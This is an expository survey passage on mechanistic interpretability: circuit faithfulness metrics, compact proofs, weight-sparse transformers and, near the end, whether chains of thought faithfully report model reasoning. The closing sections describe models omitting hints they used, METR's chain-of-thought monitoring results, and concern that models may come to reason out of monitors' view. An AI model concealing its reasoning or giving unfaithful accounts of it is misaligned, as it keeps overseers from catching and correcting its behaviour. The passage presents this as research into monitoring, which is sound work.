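Some of this came from late MLP layers rather than backups. Some of these layers push down the logit of the most likely token, and they push less when the attention layers that promote it are removed. Suppose that a head adds 3 and a later MLP responds by subtracting 2. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the output falls from 1 to 0. The head has a direct contribution of 3 and a measured importance of 1, as in the backup example, but no other part has replaced it. To tell the two cases apart, researchers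 have to compare what the later layers do with and without the head.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and ordinary text, using several families of models. They define self-repair as the change in the output minus the change in the head's own contribution. In the backup example, the output changes by −1 and the head's contribution by −3, so self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and removing a helpful head improved its prediction.

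Part of the repair doesn't require any head or neuron to respond. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the residual stream makes the stream smaller, so the final normalisation step scales up everything that remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct token has a logit of 10, that one head supplies 0.5 of it, and that removing the head increases the scaling by 2%. The new logit is

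(10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69,

so the fall is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as a rough guide. This kind of repair is a side effect of the intervention. They warn that other cases may be too, because nobody trained these models to run with parts missing.

GPT-2's backup heads are harder to dismiss as a side effect, because they sometimes copy names in ordinary text, with nothing removed. They also begin copying when researchers give them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first to do it produces a signal that stops the others from repeating it. They also note evidence against this idea, including that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups.

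Layers also counteract one another in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to partly oppose what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The later layer also adjusted its correction to the strength of the earlier layer's contribution. An ablation in one of these models may therefore remove something that the next layer would have partly cancelled. GPT-2 shows no such pattern, so the standard case may be easier to analyse in this respect than more recent models.

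Rushing and Nanda think that circuit analysis can still work when self-repair is incomplete. To find a circuit, researchers only need to decide which parts matter, and a few parts usually matter far more than the rest. A head whose measured effect drops from 3 to 1 will still stand out. This argument is weaker for the name movers, since removing all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues still found them because path patching to the logits measures direct contributions.

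### What the 87% measures

The circuit's reported faithfulness is 87%. With everything outside its 26 heads ablated, the average logit difference was 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in different ways.

In the original test, Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with its average over prompts containing three unrelated names. They also specified the positions at which each head in the circuit would be left unablated. Miller and colleagues report most of their scores as plots, but the directions of the changes are clear.

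| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between parts (edges) instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Replace outputs with values from another prompt instead of an average | Lower, though not reliably so for edges |
| Stop distinguishing between positions in the text | Lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the average | Higher |
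| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Much higher |

Ablating a head changes what every later part receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one later part receives. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating heads, so the test with edges and specified positions is closer to their hypothesis. A score well over 100% on that test is a bad result because it means the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's does.

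The order of averaging sounds like a trivial detail, but two prompts are enough to show its effect. Suppose that the full model's logit differences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives

(3 + 0.5) / (4 + 0.1) ≈ 85%.

Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 500%, which average 287.5%. The second prompt dominates the average because the full model scores the two names almost equally, so a small error becomes a large percentage. In the real data, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Even without these outliers, the scores varied widely, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts, so it may be a poor explanation of the model's output for any particular sentence.

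Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other published circuits, one that completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model and one that identifies which of three sports an athlete plays. Part of the disagreement over the sports circuit comes from the choice of replacement values. Replacing all of the model's internal values with averages reduces its accuracy to chance, about one third. Replacing them with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport makes the model name that sport, so it is never right.

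Some of these differences arise because the tests measure different things. A name mover's average output still indicates that a name should come next, but not which one. Replacing the output with zeros removes both pieces of information. A test with zeros therefore also measures whether the circuit can determine that a name is needed, which the averages would already indicate.

Miller and colleagues confirmed the point on tiny transformers whose weights other researchers had compiled from known programs. One of these models has a connection that carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing the connection's values with zeros destroys this information, but replacing them with values from another prompt preserves it, so whether the connection belongs to the "true" circuit depends on the type of ablation. Earlier work had found that three automatic methods failed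 to recover the true circuits fully. Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuits using the same type of ablation as the search methods and adapted two of the methods to work on edges. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly.

A faithfulness score can therefore be informative if researchers state which ablation they used and explain why it suits the behaviour they want to explain. A score that depends on the order of averaging or the number of reference prompts is harder to defend, since neither is related to how GPT-2 chooses a name.

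### Many circuits for the same function

Even when researchers agree on a test, more than one explanation may pass it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

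The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR perfectly with everything else removed, and found 85. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. An algorithm passed if changing those neurons affected the network exactly as changing the corresponding steps affected the algorithm. Both algorithms passed, and they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

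The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had just one valid interpretation of its circuits. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

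XOR has only four input combinations, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Language offers far more, and a language model must use the same weights for many tasks. But the problem persisted in a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, though they argue that anyone who thinks so should show why.

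One reply, which they discuss themselves, is that explanations don't have to be unique to be useful. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, make the same predictions in different terms. On this view, several accounts of a network are acceptable as long as each predicts what happens when someone intervenes.

That condition rules out some explanations. Wang and colleagues compared two GPT-2 circuits that both match the intact model fairly well, but the smaller one wrongly implies that GPT-2 will fail without its name movers. Someone who preferred the simpler explanation would have chosen that circuit. In the XOR network, though, two different algorithms passed a strict intervention test. Either might be good enough for someone who only wants to control the network's output, but the test doesn't show which one the network uses.

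### What newer benchmarks fix

Researchers have since agreed on some common tests. *MIB* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, specifies the models, the tasks, the altered prompts used for interventions and the scoring rules. Methods that estimate each part's effect and methods that learn which parts to keep scored best in its first results.

The benchmark also scores faithfulness across a range of circuit sizes. Researchers submit circuits of several sizes, or a ranking of parts, and the score is the area under a graph of faithfulness against size. This rewards methods that stay faithful with few parts, and prevents researchers from reporting only the size that scores best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which combining several methods and discarding parts with unstable measured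 effects both helped.

These rules make comparisons between methods fairer because they apply the same ablations to every entry. But those ablations may not be the right ones for a given question, and two quite different circuits could still get the same score.

They also test only where a circuit is. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that people still do most of the work of explaining what the parts do, and proposes the first benchmark for AI agents that attempt this step. The indirect-object circuit would be a poor test for such agents, because an agent that has read about this well-known circuit can describe its parts without running any experiments on GPT-2. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads but wrongly credits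 their discovery to Anthropic, rather than to Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

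## Small transformers in which the cost of a short explanation can be measured

The faithfulness scores of GPT-2's indirect-object circuit depended on the values that researchers substituted for the parts they removed. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) avoid that choice in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation to prove that a model gets at least a certain share of inputs right, and wherever the explanation leaves a value open, they assume the one that would hurt accuracy most. A better explanation gives a shorter proof and guarantees higher accuracy.

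*Evaluating Explanations* points out that this can grade the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation found by any method. Proof length, counted in arithmetic operations, measures simplicity, though so far only for very small models.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

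They all work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The attention score rises by about 1.236 for each step up in value, so a number gets about e^1.236 ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. Given 5, 12, 40 and 9, the head attends almost entirely to 40 and copies it to the output.

That explanation is easy to read, but proofs can differ in how much of it they use. The simplest proof uses none of it and consists of running the model on every input. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 inputs, and checking them all takes about 2^47 (141 trillion) operations.

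A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head averages what it copies. Gross and colleagues show that the model must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, which keep the largest and last numbers and contain at most three different numbers. For 5, 12, 40 and 9, these include 5, 5, 40, 9 and 12, 12, 40, 9. There are at most 64^3 = 262,144 combinations of three numbers to consider. The order of the numbers hardly affects the model, so the researchers can assume the least favourable order without losing much.

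The shortest proofs also use the finding that larger numbers get more attention. They group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the group. Gross and colleagues tried 100 versions of this idea, which brings the total to 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
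| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Group the smaller numbers together | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Group them and use cheaper approximations of the model's matrices | 2^21 | 28.3% | 2^13 |

Unexplained dimensions are the values we would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour, if the structure the proof assumes is right. Using more of the mechanism reduces their number from about a billion to about 8,000 but also lowers the guarantee. The proof with three different numbers offers the best trade-off, since it needs about 4 million times fewer operations than running every input and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points lower.

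Proofs save more computation when the input is longer. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models on lists of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. Running a model on every list of 20 would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. A proof that uses three different numbers takes less than two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy on those lists.

### What the guarantee measures

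Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees partly because they simplify the model more. To separate faithfulness from length, Gross and colleagues applied the same kind of proof to all 151 models. Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. In an average model, this pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next-strongest one, but the ratio varies. Models with a higher ratio, for which the assumption is more faithful, tended to get better guarantees. This supports using the guarantee to grade faithfulness, although even in the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for only 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

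The guarantee also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Suppose every input is of type A or type B. One part of a model adds 10 to the right answer's score for type A and 0 for type B, while another part adds 0 for type A and 10 for type B, so the total is always 10. A proof that takes the minimum of each part separately guarantees only 0, because it combines the first part's value for type B with the second part's value for type A. A proof that adds the two parts for each type before taking the minimum guarantees 10.

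A trick of this kind raised one guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% without noticeably changing the length. Gross and colleagues knew where to use it because they had studied which parts of the model vary little, so some of the improvement reflects better understanding. Still, a low guarantee may mean that the explanation is poor or just that nobody has found the right algebra.

### Why small errors ruin short proofs

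An explanation usually leaves many small terms unexplained. Suppose 100 such terms are each at most 0.1 in size. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and add up to 10. If each is exactly 0.1 in size and their signs are random and independent, the total is typically about √100 × 0.1 = 1. If the right answer leads by 5, the model is almost certainly correct, but a proof must still rule out the worst case.

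Errors can grow even faster when matrices are multiplied. In the model Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the attention scores come from a product of four matrices. The researchers removed the main patterns from these matrices and asked how much the remainder could change the gap between two scores.

| How they bounded the change | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four matrices and look | 1.85 |
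| Remove more patterns, then bound the differences within each row | 5.67 |
| Multiply the largest amounts by which each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Multiply a cheaper measure of each matrix's size | 2,732 |

On this scale, each number's attention score is about 7 higher than that of the number just below it. An error of 1.85 therefore hardly matters, but a proof that can't rule out an error of 2,732 is useless. Multiplying the matrices would show how large the error is, but that is one of the slow steps that the shortest proofs have to avoid.

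The leftover matrices look like noise. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, readable reason why random errors don't build up across a network. If so, even an excellent explanation might never lead to a short proof with a strong guarantee. They suggest estimating the typical case instead, which would give about 1 in the example with 100 terms. This seems reasonable for average accuracy on random inputs, but it would be risky if the terms were related in some undetected way, or if someone chose inputs that made them add up instead of cancelling.

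*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to small models with MLPs. These models add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. Earlier researchers had found a readable algorithm for the task but treated the MLP as a black box. The paper describes the MLP's part as numerical integration (approximating an integral with a sum) and supports this explanation with a formal proof.

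Nobody knows whether such proofs can work for large models. Gross and colleagues argue that the same obstacles would make networks hard to understand even if nobody tried to prove anything. This is fair when a proof is weak because researchers have missed some structure. But if the leftover terms have no structure, we can learn little about the quality of the explanation from a weak guarantee.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

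Gross and colleagues tried to explain models after ordinary training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero, so that there would be less to explain.

They begin with a dense network, in which nearly every weight is nonzero. After each training step, they keep the weights in each matrix that are largest in absolute value and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the share they keep, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels, which are the individual numbers in the residual stream. This makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

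The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a program looks for the smallest circuit of single neurons and channels that performs well enough. It learns which parts to keep by minimising a combination of the circuit's errors and its size, and it freezes the rest at their average values over the training text. "Well enough" usually meant a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

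### How one model closes a quotation mark

A Python string has to close with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and its main steps involve two neurons and one attention head.

| Step | If the string opened with a double mark | If it opened with a single mark |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron detects an opening mark | Positive | Positive |
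| Another neuron classifies the mark | Positive | Negative |
| The head finds the mark using the detector | Attends to the opening mark | Attends to the opening mark |
| The head copies the classifier's value to the end | Raises the double mark's logit | Raises the single mark's logit |

The head needs both neurons because the detector supplies its key and the classifier supplies its value. The query at the end of the text is roughly constant. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant, the model's loss on its training text rose less than a fifth as much as when they set the query to zero.

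This is about as readable as explanations of language models get, but it doesn't cover everything these parts do. The two neurons and the relevant channels of the head have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9. Gao and colleagues also found that some but not all of the circuit's nodes had a single meaning across the whole training text.

### Predicting a mistake with long lists

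Another task is to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it sits inside another list. Gao and colleagues found that the model estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. A later head checks whether the average is high enough for two brackets.

Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give an average of 2/40 = 0.05, while one in 8 tokens gives 1/8 = 0.125, so the short flat list looks more deeply nested than the long nested one. The researchers therefore predicted that very long nested lists would fool the model, and that extra unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make a flat list look nested. Both predictions were correct. Long lists fooled the complete model as well as the circuit, and also fooled dense models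 of similar ability.

Like the extra "Mary" that made GPT-2 err, this is better evidence than a high score on the original task, because the explanation led the researchers to errors they might not have thought to look for. But they had to tidy the circuit by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and scaling up others to compensate. The parts they left out have 1,217 edges to the rest of the network.

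These circuits are also favourable cases. The researchers manually interpreted circuits for three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

### Smaller circuits and a large bill

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted its training text about equally well. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at the same accuracy.

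Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Better software could reduce the gap, but part of it comes from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second when multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but about 60 trillion on other arithmetic, and scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models like theirs will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls this inefficiency a "terrible cost" and describes having to train a special model as a downside they accept in return for clean circuits.

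Holding more weights at zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights makes its circuits smaller and its predictions better. But the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge.

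When leogao (2025) announced the results in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could handle larger circuits, such as those for the goals and principles behind important decisions. The paper acknowledges that complex behaviour in more capable models would produce enormous circuits, which people might need AI tools to read.

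### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Because frontier models are dense, Gao and colleagues also tried using sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and added "bridges" before each attention and MLP sublayer. A bridge translates the activations of one model into those of the other. The training objective favors accurate predictions from runs that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other.

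In one test, the researchers gave the models a string that began with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's channel for the type of mark to indicate a single mark, then used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar test of whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

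These results are promising but preliminary, since the researchers chose both channels by hand. They show that a readable channel in the sparse model can help find a direction that controls the dense model, but not that the dense model closes strings using the same circuit. Gao and colleagues also report that sparse and dense models do poorly at predicting the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts, but models can make the same errors for different reasons.

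### Readable circuits that may be unfaithful

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's true computations.

This is a real possibility because the search program rewards a circuit for doing the task, whether or not it does so the way the complete model does. The program might therefore find parts that could do the task alone but that the model mostly uses for something else. Gao and colleagues checked for this by deleting each circuit from the complete model, which badly damaged performance. So the parts do matter to the model, though they might do something different when the rest of the network is running.

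Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. In this test, researchers replace the values of the supposedly irrelevant parts with values drawn from other texts, rather than freezing them at their averages. They also swap values that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is faithful, the model should perform about as well after both changes. In early experiments, even the first change alone made the test much harder to pass than the one that uses averages.

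The circuits for quotation marks and nested lists have better support than the rest, because the researchers tested individual nodes by hand and, for lists, correctly predicted new errors. The 16-fold difference in circuit size is less informative about faithfulness, because a circuit that can do a task may not be the mechanism the model uses.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study when a single weight matters in ordinary text rather than on a chosen task. They set the weight to zero, find the tokens whose predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a rule describing those tokens. One weight, for example, matters mainly around words such as "called" and "shouted".

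A good rule covers the places where the weight matters and leaves out the rest. As an invented example, suppose removing the weight raises a model's loss from 2.00 to 2.10. If restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.01, that undoes 90% of the damage. If restoring it only everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.09, that undoes 10%. A rule passes if restoring the weight where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage, restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half the text.

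| Model | Weights that passed on the text used to write the rule | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights in the MLP layers. For Pythia-70m, nearly all the successful rules failed on new text, which shows how easily a language model can write a plausible rule for a weight that has no simple role. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no rule that passed reliably. A successful rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

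### Does opacity come from the architecture or the training?

The two story models make a good comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same collection of simple stories. The main difference is that training held about 98% of the sparse model's weights at zero. Its nonzero weights passed more than six times as often as the dense model's, so training can have a large effect even when the architecture is the same.

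The comparison could favour sparse models because the dense model has about 50 times as many nonzero weights, so each one tends to have a smaller effect, which is harder to measure reliably. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. This largely addresses the concern, although the dense models had few weights with large effects to compare.

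The compiled transformers that Miller and colleagues used to check circuit-finding methods are more direct evidence that the architecture doesn't force a model to be opaque. Researchers fully understand these models because a person designed what the weights do. Ordinary training optimizes weights only for prediction, so they needn't be readable. Even in the models that find the largest of four numbers, where the architecture is about as simple as a transformer can be, training left the noise that undermined the shortest proofs.

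Architecture still matters. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) lets only the most active neurons in each MLP layer pass on a signal. It reports that the neurons mostly have single meanings, and that moderately wider layers can make up for the lost performance even when very few neurons are active. If this holds for larger models, limiting active neurons could be more efficient than removing weights. Gao and colleagues also adjusted the architecture to get clean circuits, for example by using unusually small attention heads.

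Sparsity doesn't always help, however. In a comparison of sparse and dense image models, the sparse ones had circuits with about 2.5 times fewer edges, but they used a similar or larger share of the nodes. Neither their neurons nor their autoencoder features were consistently easier to interpret, so it is risky to treat a small number of edges as proof of legibility.

Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons are as compact a basis as autoencoder features. Dense language models may therefore be less opaque than advocates of sparse training assume.

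### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends using models that are interpretable from the start when a decision matters, with examples from criminal justice, health care and computer vision. She warns that trying to explain black boxes instead is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do serious harm.

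*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which makes the same case as Rudin, argues that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, despite the usual objection that a readable model will be less accurate. It argues that developers should try to build an interpretable model that is just as accurate, but that most never do. In one of its examples of harm, Google replaced the official air quality index with a private company's black-box model during the 2018 California wildfires.

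Sparse transformers provide some support for this view. Gao and colleagues compared models with equal loss and found smaller circuits in the sparse ones, so the smaller circuits didn't come with worse predictions. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, which may be possible for a small model of Python code and impossible for a frontier model. With a fixed budget, a developer who insists on sparsity gets a less capable model.

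Sparse transformers also do not meet Rudin's standard that a model should provide the reasoning behind each prediction. Their readable circuits cover only a few simple tasks, so most of their outputs remain unexplained.

Her argument is strongest for narrow decisions, such as estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending, where a model may need only a modest number of meaningful inputs. A court can reasonably demand a readable model for that decision even if nobody can build a readable chatbot. For general language models, Gao and colleagues raise the more pessimistic possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, any model that matched them would be hard to explain, however it was trained.

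## A model's own account of its reasoning

Attribution graphs and circuit diagrams are hard to read without training, but a language model will give anybody who asks a much easier explanation in ordinary English. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, then carry the 1 and add it to the tens.

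The trace of Haiku's internal computation showed one route for the last digit of the sum and another for its approximate size, with no carrying step. The trace is incomplete, so the researchers may have missed one, but their interventions gave evidence for the two routes.

The school method also gives 95, so a reader who checked the explanation by redoing the sum would find no error. The mismatch probably arises because Haiku's training text contains many human explanations of carrying but none of the lookup features that Haiku uses. Training rewarded Haiku for getting sums right and for writing the way people write, but didn't require its explanations to match how it computes the sums.

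Haiku wrote its explanation after giving the answer, so the explanation can't have contributed to the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, in a text called a chain of thought. Each new token can draw on the tokens already written, so this text can affect the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought present them as a way to make models interpretable. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes are dangerous, at 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

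### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is faithful by adding a hint to the question. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the feature affected the models' answers, but none of the chains of thought mentioned it.

In 2025 Anthropic ran a test of this kind on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model answered multiple-choice questions without help, then answered them again with a clue to the right answer. One clue was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured A, and another was grading code that accepted only A. When a wrong answer became right, the researchers assumed that the model had used the clue and checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. The chain of thought mentioned clues like the professor's remark in 60% of these cases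 and clues like the grading code in 0%, according to METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeated the test and got the same results within the margin of error. It also found a flaw in the test, which is that a wrong answer can become right by luck. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 questions twice, with no clue either time, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time.

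Suppose a model fails 100 questions and then gets them again with clues. It uses the clue on 20, answers all 20 correctly and mentions the clue in its written reasoning each time. It ignores the clue on the other 80 but gets 24 of them right by luck. Its reasoning mentions the clue for only 20 of its 44 right answers, so it scores 45% even though it left out no clue that it used.

In a later paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers assumed that every option was equally likely when they corrected for guessing. METR points out that a model can often rule out an option or two before guessing, which makes a lucky guess more likely. METR also found that the scores were sensitive to how the researchers presented the clues. The exact percentages therefore mean little, though guessing alone can't easily explain a rate of 0%.

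Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent argument each time. Someone who saw only one of the arguments might find it convincing. The study classed 16.3% of question pairs as unfaithful for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for DeepSeek R1. Madsen (2024), in *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing*, found that the faithfulness of models' explanations of their own outputs depends on the model and the task, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence about another.

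### When a model needs its written steps

METR mainly argues that chains of thought can be very informative without being fully faithful. It recommends treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses when a task is too long to do in one pass, rather than as a report on the model's reasoning. A model doesn't have to write about a clue it can use in one pass, but if it takes several steps to work the clue out, some of that work should appear in the text.

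To test this, METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with 199 hard maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, which are difficult to guess. For each model, it kept the problems the model got wrong in all ten attempts. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. An easy clue stated the answer, while a harder one might hide it in a sum or a riddle. METR measured a clue's difficulty by showing a model the clue alone and asking for the answer with no written reasoning. If the model assigned almost no probability to the right answer, METR classed the clue as needing a chain of thought.

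METR then compared two standards of faithfulness. The strict standard requires the chain of thought to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed standard also accepts a chain of thought that shows every major step of working out the clue. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 to get 16, then adds 7 to get 23. This fails the strict standard because the model made up the dream instead of acknowledging the clue, but it passes the relaxed standard because it shows all the arithmetic.

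Models were unreliable by the strict standard, even on hard clues, but they almost never failed the relaxed standard when they needed the chain of thought. METR examined 21,272 such runs, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 or the open model Qwen3-235B had used a clue, and found only three that were plausibly unfaithful.

METR also gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, and asked it to judge whether the original model had used a clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without one. It caught about 99% even when the clue was so easy that the original model needed no written reasoning. If a chain of thought makes no progress and then arrives at the right number, that can show that the answer came from something else.

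These figures probably overstate how well such monitoring would work in practice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored the clues, so METR used an unnatural prompt that pushed models to use them. That prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. The runs with clues involved problems the model couldn't solve, while the others involved problems it could, so the judge may partly have been recognising failed attempts at hard problems. A false alarm rate of 3.8% would also mean 38,000 false alarms in a million ordinary runs.

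The argument also doesn't cover behaviour that needs no written steps. METR's examples include flattering the user and considering a protected characteristic when reading a CV. Such a bias could influence a hiring decision in a single pass through the network, and a rejected applicant who read the chain of thought might find no sign of it.

Whether a model needs its chain of thought is also a separate question from whether that chain of thought describes its computation correctly. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues proposed scoring a chain of thought by how much the model's answer depends on it. A model that can do the task in one pass will score low even if its written steps match what it did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examined this measure in 2024 and questioned whether low scores show unfaithfulness rather than just skill at the task.

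Models may need written steps less over time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning its chain of thought is a less reliable guide to its behaviour. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules, so the drop in monitorability doesn't mean the model behaves worse. Still, OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading chains of thought.

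Astra also uses a looped transformer, a design that runs information through the same layers more than once so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything. The safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models did all their reasoning without writing any of it out. They did not necessarily think the loops had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

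### Turning an activation into text and back

Because a model's own account can leave things out, another option is to translate its internal state directly into words. Two groups at Anthropic published methods for this in 2026. The first method, from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), has the same basic structure as a sparse autoencoder but uses a short text instead of a list of active features.

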